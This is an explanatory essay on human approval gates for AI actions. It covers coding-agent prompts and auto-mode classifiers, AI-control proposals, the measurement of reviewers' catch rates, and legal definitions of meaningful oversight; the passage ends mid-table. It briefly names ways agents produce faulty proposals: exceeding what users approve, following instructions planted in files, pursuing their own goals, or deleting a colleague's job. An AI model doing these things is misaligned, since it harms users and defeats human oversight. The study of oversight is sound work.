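# Rubber-stamp approval and the trade-off between meaningful human control and throughput

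## Human approval of AI decisions and why its quality matters for growth

Human approval is a safety arrangement in which an AI system proposes an action and a person decides whether it goes ahead. Similar checks existed before AI. Banks ask for a second signature on large payments, and in many hospitals a pharmacist checks a prescription before anyone dispenses it. AI has made human approval more important because software now makes so many decisions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), traces automation from mechanised production lines to systems that analyse data and make decisions with minimal human involvement.

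Many proposals for keeping AI safe rely on a person to approve or reject the AI's recommendations before they take effect. The safety this adds depends on how carefully the person reviews each recommendation, and careful review takes time.

### The approval gate

An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person accepts or rejects it. Programmers who work with coding agents meet approval gates every day. A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or modified a file.

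In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal log of incidents, a user typed "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have been a colleague's. An approval gate holds the deletion until the user approves it, which gives the user a chance to notice the mistake. But a delete command looks much the same whoever owns the job, so only a user who stops to check the job's name will see that anything is wrong.

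Anthropic has since taken the person out of most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) noted that users approved 97% of the prompts, and announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, a model called a classifier sorts actions into safe and risky ones, and the safe ones go ahead. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user directly. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that a business runs on) themselves.

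### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for human involvement come largely from the debate about military robots. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, divided robotic weapons into three groups. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and use force only when a person commands it. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both on its own, but an operator can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input.

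The terms also apply easily outside weapons. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene. The difference is clearest when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the action doesn't happen and work piles up, whereas with a human on the loop, the action goes ahead along with any mistake in it. A Claude Code user who answers a prompt before each command is in the loop, while one who runs the agent in auto mode and watches the screen, ready to stop it, is on the loop.

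Governments now use the phrase "in the loop" in policy. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a White House rule that bars agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. DiNapoli observes that the phrase generally conveys "a degree of direct human involvement". It places a person in the process without specifying what they do there, so it covers both an official who studies each file for an hour and one who signs the whole stack unopened.

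### What tool-AI proposals ask of people

Tool AI advises people or carries out bounded tasks and leaves consequential decisions to them. The well-known proposals for tool AI differ in what they reserve for people, and none of them requires human approval for every action.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues against building AI that could replace humanity. He sorts systems by autonomy, generality and capability. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but has little generality or capability, while AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human players at Go, is highly capable in one narrow field. Aguirre is comfortable with systems like these, wants much more care with any that combine two of the properties, and wants nobody, for now, to build one that has all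 three in full.

Aguirre's test for a tool is whether it is under meaningful human control. People must be centrally involved in what the system does and must not delegate "key important decisions" to it. Where the system acts by itself, there must be a guarantee that limits what it can do. Aguirre uses "guarantee" as other safety-critical fields do, to mean a numerical probability that something happens, together with a reason to believe the number. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. Aguirre thinks such proofs are possible today for short programs and simple properties, and hopes AI will extend them to much larger programs.

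Aguirre therefore allows AI systems to take many actions without human approval, provided they stay within a boundary that someone has good reason to trust. Much then depends on which decisions count as key, and the term is not precise enough to tell. Aguirre also wrote that most AI systems of the time already kept people centrally involved, which was a fair description of chatbots but is less accurate for an agent left running for hours. He acknowledges that cures for diseases will take longer under his plan, which he calls "a real cost", but he expects that humanity may lose surprisingly little overall.

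Aguirre cites the engineer K. Eric Drexler for the idea of building general ability from parts that people can monitor and understand. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of task-focused services, including some that develop new services, in place of a single machine mind with its own goals. Drexler responded to the worry that human involvement would slow such a system, and that competition would therefore push people out of it, by separating participation, guidance and monitoring. Participation means that a person acts inside the process, which may have to wait for them. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching what the process does and produces so that someone can intervene. Guidance and monitoring take place outside the loop, so on Drexler's account they need not delay it.

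Drexler makes this claim only about basic AI research, meaning algorithms, training methods and the tools for developing them. He excludes applications that act directly on the world, and expects many of those to need extensive human involvement during development. In biomedical research, for example, he notes that law and institutional rules already require strong oversight of clinical applications and of experiments on living subjects. An economy consists mostly of applications, so his argument leaves the larger part of the problem open.

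Drexler distinguishes decisions by how quickly they must be made. Where speed is decisive, as in missile guidance or financial trading, he expects competition to push control towards machines. Strategic decisions allow time for thought, and a system that could make an excellent decision could also offer a person several excellent options, so senior decision makers would have little reason to give up their authority. Drexler adds that under time pressure a decision maker could scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice". A person would still be choosing, but with hardly any scrutiny, so any safety would have to come from the quality of the options.

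Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, would give even more of the routine checking to a machine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals to pursue in the world. In research, it would keep a range of competing theories, assign each a probability, and suggest experiments likely to distinguish between them. People would perform or simulate the experiments and enter the results.

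The same system could act as a guardrail on more autonomous AI. When another system proposed an action, the Scientist AI would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them. It would reject the action if that probability exceeded a set threshold, and it could pass ambiguous or high-risk cases to people. People would set the threshold according to how much risk they will tolerate, but they would review only the cases passed to them. Bengio and colleagues say that more research must establish whether such a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

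An economy with a human in every decision loop is thus an extreme case that none of these papers recommends, but it is useful to study because it shows most clearly how review limits throughput. The milder proposals do not automatically avoid this limit, because each keeps some decisions for people, and the number of those decisions may grow along with everything else that AI does.

### Describing a reviewer in numbers

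One quantity for comparing approval gates is the error rate, p, which is the share of proposals reaching the reviewer that should be rejected. If a coding agent sends its user 200 requests in a day and the user should refuse 4 of them, p is 2%. Faulty proposals count toward p whatever their cause. The causes Anthropic lists include agents taking more initiative than the user would approve, misjudging how far a command's effects will spread, following instructions an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and pursuing goals of their own.

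The catch rate, d, is the share of faulty proposals that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer rejects. A user who rejects 3 of the 4 bad requests and 2 of the 196 good ones has a catch rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Engineers often report the miss rate, 1 − d, instead of the catch rate. Anthropic, for instance, grades its classifier by its false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that get through (1 − d), and its false-positive rate (f).

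The catch rate d and the false alarm rate f mean little on their own. A reviewer can catch every bad decision by refusing everything, but the work then stops. Approving everything avoids false alarms but lets every bad decision through.

Review time, t, is the number of minutes a person spends reviewing one request. At half a minute each, the 200 requests take 100 minutes of the user's day. Throughput is the number of decisions that pass the approval gate in a given period. A reviewer who spends half a minute on each request can handle at most 120 in an hour. If each request takes five minutes, perhaps because the user has to find out who owns a job before letting the agent delete it, the maximum is 12. Once requests are queuing, a faster agent lengthens the queue without increasing throughput.

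### The question

In an economy where AI systems do most of the work but a person must still approve every decision, companies can add computers much faster than they can add human review time. If people carefully review every decision, their time seems to limit how fast output can grow. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls this scarce resource "human verification bandwidth". If people approve without looking, they remove that limit but also lose the protection, since faulty proposals get through as easily as sound ones. The question is whether such an economy can have both fast growth and real oversight and, if not, whether reserving human attention for fewer decisions or making each review quicker could ease the trade-off while keeping approval meaningful.

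## What makes an approval a rubber stamp

A rubber-stamp approval is a sign-off that the reviewer would have given whether or not the proposal was faulty. It can't be recognised from the sign-off alone. When a user lets a coding agent delete a file, for example, the log looks the same whether they checked the file first or pressed the key from habit. The difference is whether they would have refused if it had been the wrong file.

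A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users have stopped checking, though people tend to rely on it because it is easy to count. Users of Claude Code approved more than nine in ten of its prompts. They may have stopped looking, but careful users would do the same if fewer than one in ten of the agent's requests deserved a refusal.

### The approval rate

Rejections come from two sources. Faulty proposals that the reviewer catches make up a share p·d of everything that arrives, where p is the error rate and d the catch rate. Sound proposals that the reviewer refuses by mistake make up a share (1 − p)·f, where f is the false-alarm rate. Everything else goes through:

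approval rate = 1 − [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

Two hypothetical offices each receive 1,000 proposals a month and never refuse a sound one. In the first, 20 proposals are faulty and the reviewer catches all 20. In the second, 200 are faulty and the reviewer catches 20. Both offices approve 980 proposals, or 98%. None of the first office's approvals are faulty, but 180 of the second's are, or about 18%.

The approval rate alone isn't enough to work out how many proposals are faulty, how many of those the reviewer catches, and how many sound proposals the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer never rejects a sound proposal, a 98% approval rate means only that 2% of all proposals were faulty and caught. For example, 4% of proposals could be faulty, with the reviewer catching half of them.

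A reviewer is a complete rubber stamp when their rejections are unrelated to faults, so that d equals f. This is true of a reviewer who approves everything, and also of one who rejects every fiftieth proposal to appear diligent. When d = f, the formula for the approval rate simplifies to 1 − f. This doesn't depend on the error rate, so the reviewer would approve proposals at the same rate even if the error rate rose tenfold. The share of faulty proposals among the approved ones, p(1 − d) divided by the approval rate, is then p, the same as it would be with no reviewer.

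The difference d − f is therefore a reasonable scale. It is 0 for a complete rubber stamp and 1 for a perfect reviewer, and the second office scores 0.1. A reviewer can score differently on different kinds of fault. A user who would refuse a command to wipe a disk may let the agent delete a colleague's job, and the approval is then a rubber stamp for the second kind of fault.

### Search warrants in Utah

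Police in the United States generally need a judge's permission to search a home or a phone. The officer submits a sworn statement of the facts, called an affidavit, and the judge should approve the search only if the affidavit shows "probable cause", roughly a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. In Utah, an electronic system times this approval step to the second.

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), the largest study of warrant review, covers 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers filed between March 2017 and January 2020 and nearly 120 judges reviewed. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved just over 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review lasted three minutes, and one in ten lasted a minute or less. For approved applications, these times include issuing the warrant.

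Denials took a median of almost seven minutes, and approvals just under three. One might expect the reverse, because one missing element is enough to deny an application, whereas a judge should find every element before approving it. The authors think judges open an application expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal.

The study compared review times with the length of the affidavits to see whether judges could have read what they approved. The median approved affidavit had 979 words. Adults read nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, so an ordinary reader would need about four minutes. Judges probably read faster, and they can skip standard wording. But even at 650 words a minute, a substantial share of the approvals came too quickly for a full reading, and the study concludes that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.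 In one case, an officer gave nearly 2,700 words of reasons for entering at night without knocking. The judge approved the request after 46 seconds, so reading all the reasons would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute.

Judges who saw early results objected that some warrants are simple. Requests to draw blood from suspected drunk drivers, for example, are urgent and nearly identical to one another. Excluding these raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds, and excluding affidavits that closely resembled others did not raise it at all.

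The study also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 is a perfect match). In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo said this suggests a "perfunctory reading". The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because some judges evidently left applications open for hours, and a few such cases can hide a relationship between length and time. With controls for the judge, the type of case and the timing, every 600 extra words went with about one extra minute, which is roughly what fast readers would need. The very short reviews are stronger evidence, because a judge can hardly have spent longer reading an application than it was open.

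None of this gives the catch rate. In the formula, that rate depends on how many applications should have failed, which De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge they do not know. Judges denied about 6% of first submissions. If every denial was right and the judges missed nothing, 6% of applications were faulty. If every denial was right but the judges caught only a quarter of the faulty applications, 24% were faulty, including about a fifth of those approved.

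The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and found "several" with thin or missing grounds, which sounds more like a few per cent than a fifth. They also read 40 of the applications that judges had approved within a minute. In one case, a judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that let police seize "a rose gold iPhone" without saying whose. The error was probably harmless, but a careful reader would have noticed it.

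Some judges approved nearly every warrant application and others fewer than 80%, even within one district. De Figueiredo and colleagues take this variation, together with the denials, as evidence that warrant review is not a pure rubber stamp, though they suspect that the judges who approve everything treat it as a formality. The comparison between judges needs some caution. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes hold an application until a more favourable judge comes on shift, so the judges do not all see the same mix of cases. The state also keeps no text of denied applications, and the researchers had to infer from shift patterns which judge denied each one.

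Utah's judiciary disputes the study. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said it had pointed out problems with the methods and inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had not made the corrections it suggested. The quoted statement does not specify the inaccuracies, but it puts the average review at about 12 minutes.

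That figure conflicts with the study less than it appears to. KSL NewsRadio called the study's three-minute figure an average, but it is a median. If nine reviews take three minutes each and a tenth takes 93, the median is three minutes and the mean is 12. The study's mean was almost 23 minutes, or about nine after the authors excluded 17 reviews that had stayed open for more than 60 hours. So the judiciary could be right about the mean even though half of all reviews ended within about three minutes.

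### Formal and real authority

A judge who approves a warrant in 40 seconds has the legal power to refuse it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how someone can hold such a power yet decide very little. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. At first neither knows what any project is worth, and some are bad enough that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Both can investigate: the subordinate learns the projects' values with probability e and the boss with probability E, and each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort.

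If the boss learns the values, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her, whatever the subordinate wants. If only the subordinate learns them, he proposes the project that he likes best. On average it is worth α·B to her, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests coincide. She cannot tell whether it is the one she would have picked. But refusing would leave her with nothing and guessing would be worse, so she accepts. Her expected gain is

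E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her effort

The second term covers the cases where she rubber-stamps. She still has formal authority, but the subordinate has made the decision. Accepting is the best she can do given what she knows, and she has been neither deceived nor lazy.

In a simple version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, the boss's favourite and the subordinate's, and α is the probability that they are the same project. A proposal is therefore wrong for the boss with probability 1 − α. She rejects a wrong proposal only if she has learned the projects' values herself, so she catches a fraction E of the wrong ones. If she learns the values for one proposal in five, and the subordinate's proposals suit her four times in five, she will approve 96% of them, and a sixth of those she approves will be wrong for her.

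She investigates until the burden of investigating a little more equals the gain, which is (1 − α·e)·B. With B at 100 and e at 0.9, the gain falls from 55 to 19 as α rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The better the subordinate's proposals suit her, the less she investigates them. That is sensible on average, but it makes her less likely to catch the occasional bad proposal. Overload has a similar effect, because a boss with many subordinates has less time for each and finds investigating more burdensome. The reviewer of an AI system that proposes many good actions has both reasons to investigate less.

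An approval can also become a rubber stamp when the reviewer gets involved too late. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who first get involved when the annual report reaches them usually have to accept it, as do outside examiners who wait for the finished thesis. By then, they don't have time to learn enough to object.

A busy reviewer can have more control than the model suggests, because it assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never harms the boss. If he might propose a harmful project, and can supply evidence she can verify, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that project out. For example, a user with no time to investigate a deletion could require the coding agent to show who owns the job. Rubber-stamping also has a benefit in the model, because a subordinate puts more effort into finding good projects when he expects the boss to check less and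 overrule him less often.

### Hard cases

Some reviewers see almost nothing that deserves rejection. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on requests for intelligence surveillance, and in nearly all its cases it hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it received 33,900 requests and denied eleven. Critics called it a rubber stamp. Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* replied that the approval rate by itself is no evidence of that. An agency loses time and reputation when a request fails, and government lawyers know from long experience what the judges will accept. The judges also commonly indicate how they plan to rule before the government files its final version, so the lawyers can fix a doubtful request or drop it.

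Clarke adds that courts approved 99.93% of more than 50,000 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps. This shows that the surveillance court is not unusual, but Clarke concedes that both kinds of review could be rubber stamps.

When p, the share of requests that are faulty, is close to zero, the approval rate is close to 100% whatever the catch rate, unless the reviewer also rejects sound requests. By the definition, a reviewer who would have approved a faulty request is a rubber stamp, even if the applicant never submits one. This does no harm as long as the applicant's requests are all sound. But sound requests can't show whether the reviewer would catch a faulty one, so testers sometimes use seeded errors, which are known faults placed among the real cases.

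Slightly more evidence is available for the surveillance court. Its presiding judge reported that, over three months in 2013, 24.4% of matters ended with substantive changes to the information supplied or the powers granted, following the court's inquiry or action. Counting each of those as a rejection would lower the approval rate for the period to about 76%. MLex (2026) reported that a former chief judge of the court offered the same defence in March, saying that its judges frequently require agencies to modify their requests. A court that sends a quarter of requests back for changes is reading at least some of them, but both accounts come from the court's own judges, and neither establishes how many of the changes corrected a real fault.

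A reviewer can also deter applicants from filing faulty proposals, so a better reviewer can have a higher approval rate. Suppose an office with no real review would receive 1,000 proposals, 200 of them faulty. It appoints a reviewer who catches 90% of faults, and applicants stop filing 190 of the faulty proposals. Now 810 proposals arrive, ten of them faulty. The reviewer rejects nine and approves 801, or about 99%. Review has kept out 199 faulty proposals, but only nine of them appear in the records as rejections.

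If deterrence is complete, the reviewer never rejects anything. The reviewer is still a real check if they would refuse a faulty proposal that did arrive. Otherwise the approvals are rubber stamps, and the protection comes entirely from the applicants' mistaken belief that someone is checking. That can work for years, but it fails as soon as an applicant submits a faulty proposal and gets away with it.

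Deterrence works best against faults that the applicant knows about. Aghion and Tirole contrast their own model with monitoring models, in which everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes, and more checking makes people behave better. Checking has less effect on honest mistakes, because applicants can't hold back requests they don't know are faulty, although the prospect of review may make them more careful. An AI system will respond to the prospect of refusal only if its training or instructions give it a reason to. Where applicants can choose their reviewer, they may respond to a strict one by just taking bad requests elsewhere, as the Utah officers did when they waited for another judge.

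The third difficult case is a reviewer who reads every page but has no power to refuse. An employee might spend an hour on a file, find a fault and sign anyway, because company rules allow no other answer or because the action has already begun. This is a rubber stamp by the definition, since the employee would have signed whether or not the file had a fault. The catch rate counts only rejections, so noticing the fault does not raise it. The overloaded boss, by contrast, has the power to refuse but not the knowledge. An approval is empty if the reviewer lacks either one, and legal tests of human involvement commonly cover both.

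The hour the employee spends on review may still do some good. If a manager reads the employee's notes and stops the action, or the applicant corrects the file after a phone call, the review has changed the outcome, although the signature contributed nothing. Anyone assessing the arrangement should look at how reliably such notes and calls change outcomes.

### Choosing a measure

These cases suggest four things to measure, and each answers a different question.

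| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | How often the reviewer refuses, and whether that changes | Whether the refused proposals were faulty, and how many faulty ones passed |
| Review time | That a review was too short for the reviewer to have read the material | Whether the reviewer spent a longer review reading |
| Rejection of known faults | The catch rate for the kinds of fault in the test | The catch rate for other kinds of fault |
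| Influence on outcomes | Changes that the reviewer brought about, including before the formal decision | Whether the changes were improvements, and what applicants never filed |

The approval rate is much more useful alongside an independent estimate of the error rate, p, which experts could produce by examining a random sample of proposals in depth. Correct rejections cannot outnumber total rejections, so the catch rate is at most (1 − approval rate) divided by p. If an audit found that an office should refuse 10% of its proposals, and the office approved 98%, it would be catching at most 20% of the bad ones. The Utah researchers could not do this calculation because they had no reliable way to judge tens of thousands of affidavits and no text for the denied ones.

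A review time of 46 seconds is strong evidence that a judge did not read 2,700 words, but a time of 20 minutes is only weak evidence that the judge did. If an employer sets a minimum review time, reviewers can easily meet it by leaving the page open while they do something else.

Testing whether a reviewer rejects known faults comes closest to the definition, because it shows directly what the reviewer does with a bad proposal. The tester also has to record false alarms, since a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every planted fault. Small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The planted faults also need to resemble the ones that matter, because a reviewer who spots every missing address may still miss an affidavit whose facts do not justify the search.

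Influence is the only one of the four that counts work done before the formal decision, such as the surveillance court's changes to draft requests. It is also easy to inflate, because a reviewer can ask for small changes to every file to look useful. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because it requires comparing what applicants file with and without a reviewer, or under a strict reviewer and a lenient one.

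Approval rates and review times take almost no effort to collect, so they are a sensible first screen for choosing which reviewers to test with planted faults. The reviewers to test are those who approve nearly everything in less time than it takes to read it.

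## What meaningful human control requires

Planted faults can show that a reviewer is a rubber stamp, but not whether the reviewer lacked information, time, skill or the power to refuse. A reviewer has meaningful human control when they have all four and can answer for the result. The phrase began as a slogan in arms control. Philosophers and lawmakers have since tried to define it precisely, but their definitions differ on what the reviewer must do.

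### From weapons to a general theory

In *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British campaign group. In November 2013 the group wrote *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memo for diplomats who were about to discuss these weapons in Geneva. The group pointed out that a person can be in the loop without controlling anything. Its example was someone who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information.

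The memo also covered weapons already in use. A commander who fires a sensor-fused munition chooses an area, and the munition searches it for something that matches a programmed description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. It strikes the first match, which could be a tractor or a school bus. Nobody approves the exact target, so the commander exercises control by keeping the area small and the time short enough that she can know what else is there. From the start, then, people could exercise control by setting limits in advance as well as by approving each action.

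Britain had already promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that governments needed to explain what they meant by control, and for some years nobody had a detailed answer.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they called tracking and tracing.

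A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, on which a commander knows that children are in a building only if he would believe it when they were there and would not believe it when they weren't. Similarly, a weapon tracks the commander's reason for sparing children if it would hold fire with children present and would behave differently without them. Holding fire once when children are present isn't enough, because the weapon might have done so for an unrelated reason.

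The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

A system can meet either condition and fail the other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Suppose a farm connects this classifier to a wolf alarm, and the engineer who installed it can discover the flaw and accepts responsibility for what the alarm does. The alarm meets the tracing condition but fails the tracking condition, because a husky in the snow will set it off and a wolf on grass may not.

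Now suppose a better classifier recognises wolves in any weather. Its makers know the few situations in which it fails, but they think the farmer is responsible for its use. The farmer accepts this responsibility but believes the alarm never fails. The alarm meets the tracking condition but not the tracing condition, because nobody both understands the alarm and feels responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worry about the same division between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

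At an approval gate, tracking people's reasons requires a high catch rate and a low false-alarm rate, so a reviewer who approves everything contributes nothing to tracking. But the condition applies to the whole system, including the AI, so a system whose proposals are nearly always right could track people's reasons well even if the human approval is worthless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require that the tracking be demonstrable, and a worthless approval can't demonstrate it.

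Meaningful human control doesn't always need an approval gate. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda, a military-law scholar, has argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that existing procedures secure it, because requiring a commander to make the necessary judgments doesn't ensure that she can. Before launching, she would have to judge how precise the weapon is, whether it can obey the laws of war in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

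In an economy full of AI, this moves some of the human work from each decision to each deployment, much as Aguirre's guaranteed boundaries do. It could save a lot of review time, provided someone actually understands the system before letting it run.

The theory doesn't settle whose reasons a system should track, or how reliably. It also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knows that a weapon can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, meets both conditions, which is why she is to blame. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the concept is still vague and contested in law.

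AI agents add another difficulty because they can carry out a user's immediate intentions, such as sending a draft, and still fail to serve the user's longer-range reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on later work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who separated the two. A user might approve fifty commands that each work as intended and end up with a program that exposes customers' data. Even a careful review of each command on its own would not have revealed the problem.

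### What an effective reviewer needs

Tracking and tracing describe a whole system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked instead what the individual overseer needs in order to reduce risk. They arrived at four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to see a risk and to know what would reduce it.
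- **Self-control:** the person can choose any available course of action and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly.

People lack causal power if they have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that everyone ignores by default. The employee who finds a fault but has to sign anyway is in this position. But an unattractive option is still a real one. An operator who could halt a production line at great cost has causal power, even if the cost makes them reluctant to use it.

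Boredom can deprive an overseer of self-control, just as drunkenness or exhaustion can. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander, the overseer lacks self-control through no fault of their own. Fitting intentions are the easiest condition to overlook when writing the rules in a job description. Someone supervising a university admissions system may have every power and all the facts, and use them to lower the ranking of applicants of a race they dislike.

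According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. This ties control to blame, because a person who couldn't have known about a fault, or couldn't have stopped it, isn't responsible for letting it through.

Sterz and colleagues do not list time as a separate condition, but they treat time pressure as something that undermines the others. An overseer with only a few seconds may not be able to understand a warning or, in an extreme case, even press the button. They also observe that having to justify decisions may make overseers more attentive, but if only an override requires a written report, some will let a doubtful output pass to avoid writing one.

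The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't say how much of each is enough, because a factory robot and a medical diagnosis require different amounts. The list is therefore more useful for finding out why a review fails than for certifying that it works. A reviewer can have a fair degree of power, information, self-control and good intentions and still miss half the faults.

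### How the law separates real review from token review

Lawmakers have to define which decisions count as automated, because rights and duties depend on it. An early attempt was Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

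An organization could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm" at the end. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), which require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

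In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to a company that made no final decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had scored a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

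Like a high approval rate, a close match between the bureau's scores and the lender's decisions doesn't by itself show that the lender's staff had stopped checking. The Court also looked at the bureau's scoring because the lender usually can't explain how the score was calculated. If only the lender's decision counted, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from anyone. The Court didn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the scoring itself to count as a decision.

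Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Sterz and colleagues set out, the overseer must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

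These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reported that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and credit, from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

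Article 14 mostly describes what the overseer must be able to do. It doesn't require them to approve each output, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. Sterz and colleagues call the article a loose collection of items and note that it covers understanding the system's output but never mentions its input. They expect that courts will have to define effective oversight. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complained that nobody has said exactly how companies should comply or who the person in the loop should be.

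California takes a third route, giving consumers notice, access and opt-out rights when a business uses automated technology for a significant decision, such as one about a job or a loan. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) put the wider package of rules into effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions by 1 January 2027.

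These rights apply only if the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output without human involvement. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the agency dropped that to simplify the rules for businesses.

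Some members of the public objected to the California Privacy Protection Agency that companies could now avoid the rules by having an employee glance at the output, and said that businesses had used the same strategy to get around New York City's law on hiring algorithms. They asked the agency to require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency declined in *FSOR Appendix B*, which collects its replies. It reasoned that a reviewer must analyse the output, which already includes devoting the necessary time, and called its test "a clear performance-based standard".

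That description is generous, because California's test lists the knowledge, activities and powers required of the reviewer, whereas a performance standard would normally specify a result, such as a share of faulty decisions the reviewer must catch. The agency also told businesses that the reviewer need not analyse "all" information, which looks less demanding than the European guidelines.

| Law | What the reviewer needs | What depends on it | When it applies |
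|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all relevant data | Without real review, the limits on solely automated decisions apply | Since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ability to understand, override and stop the system, with competence, training, authority and support | Compliance with the duty to provide oversight | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
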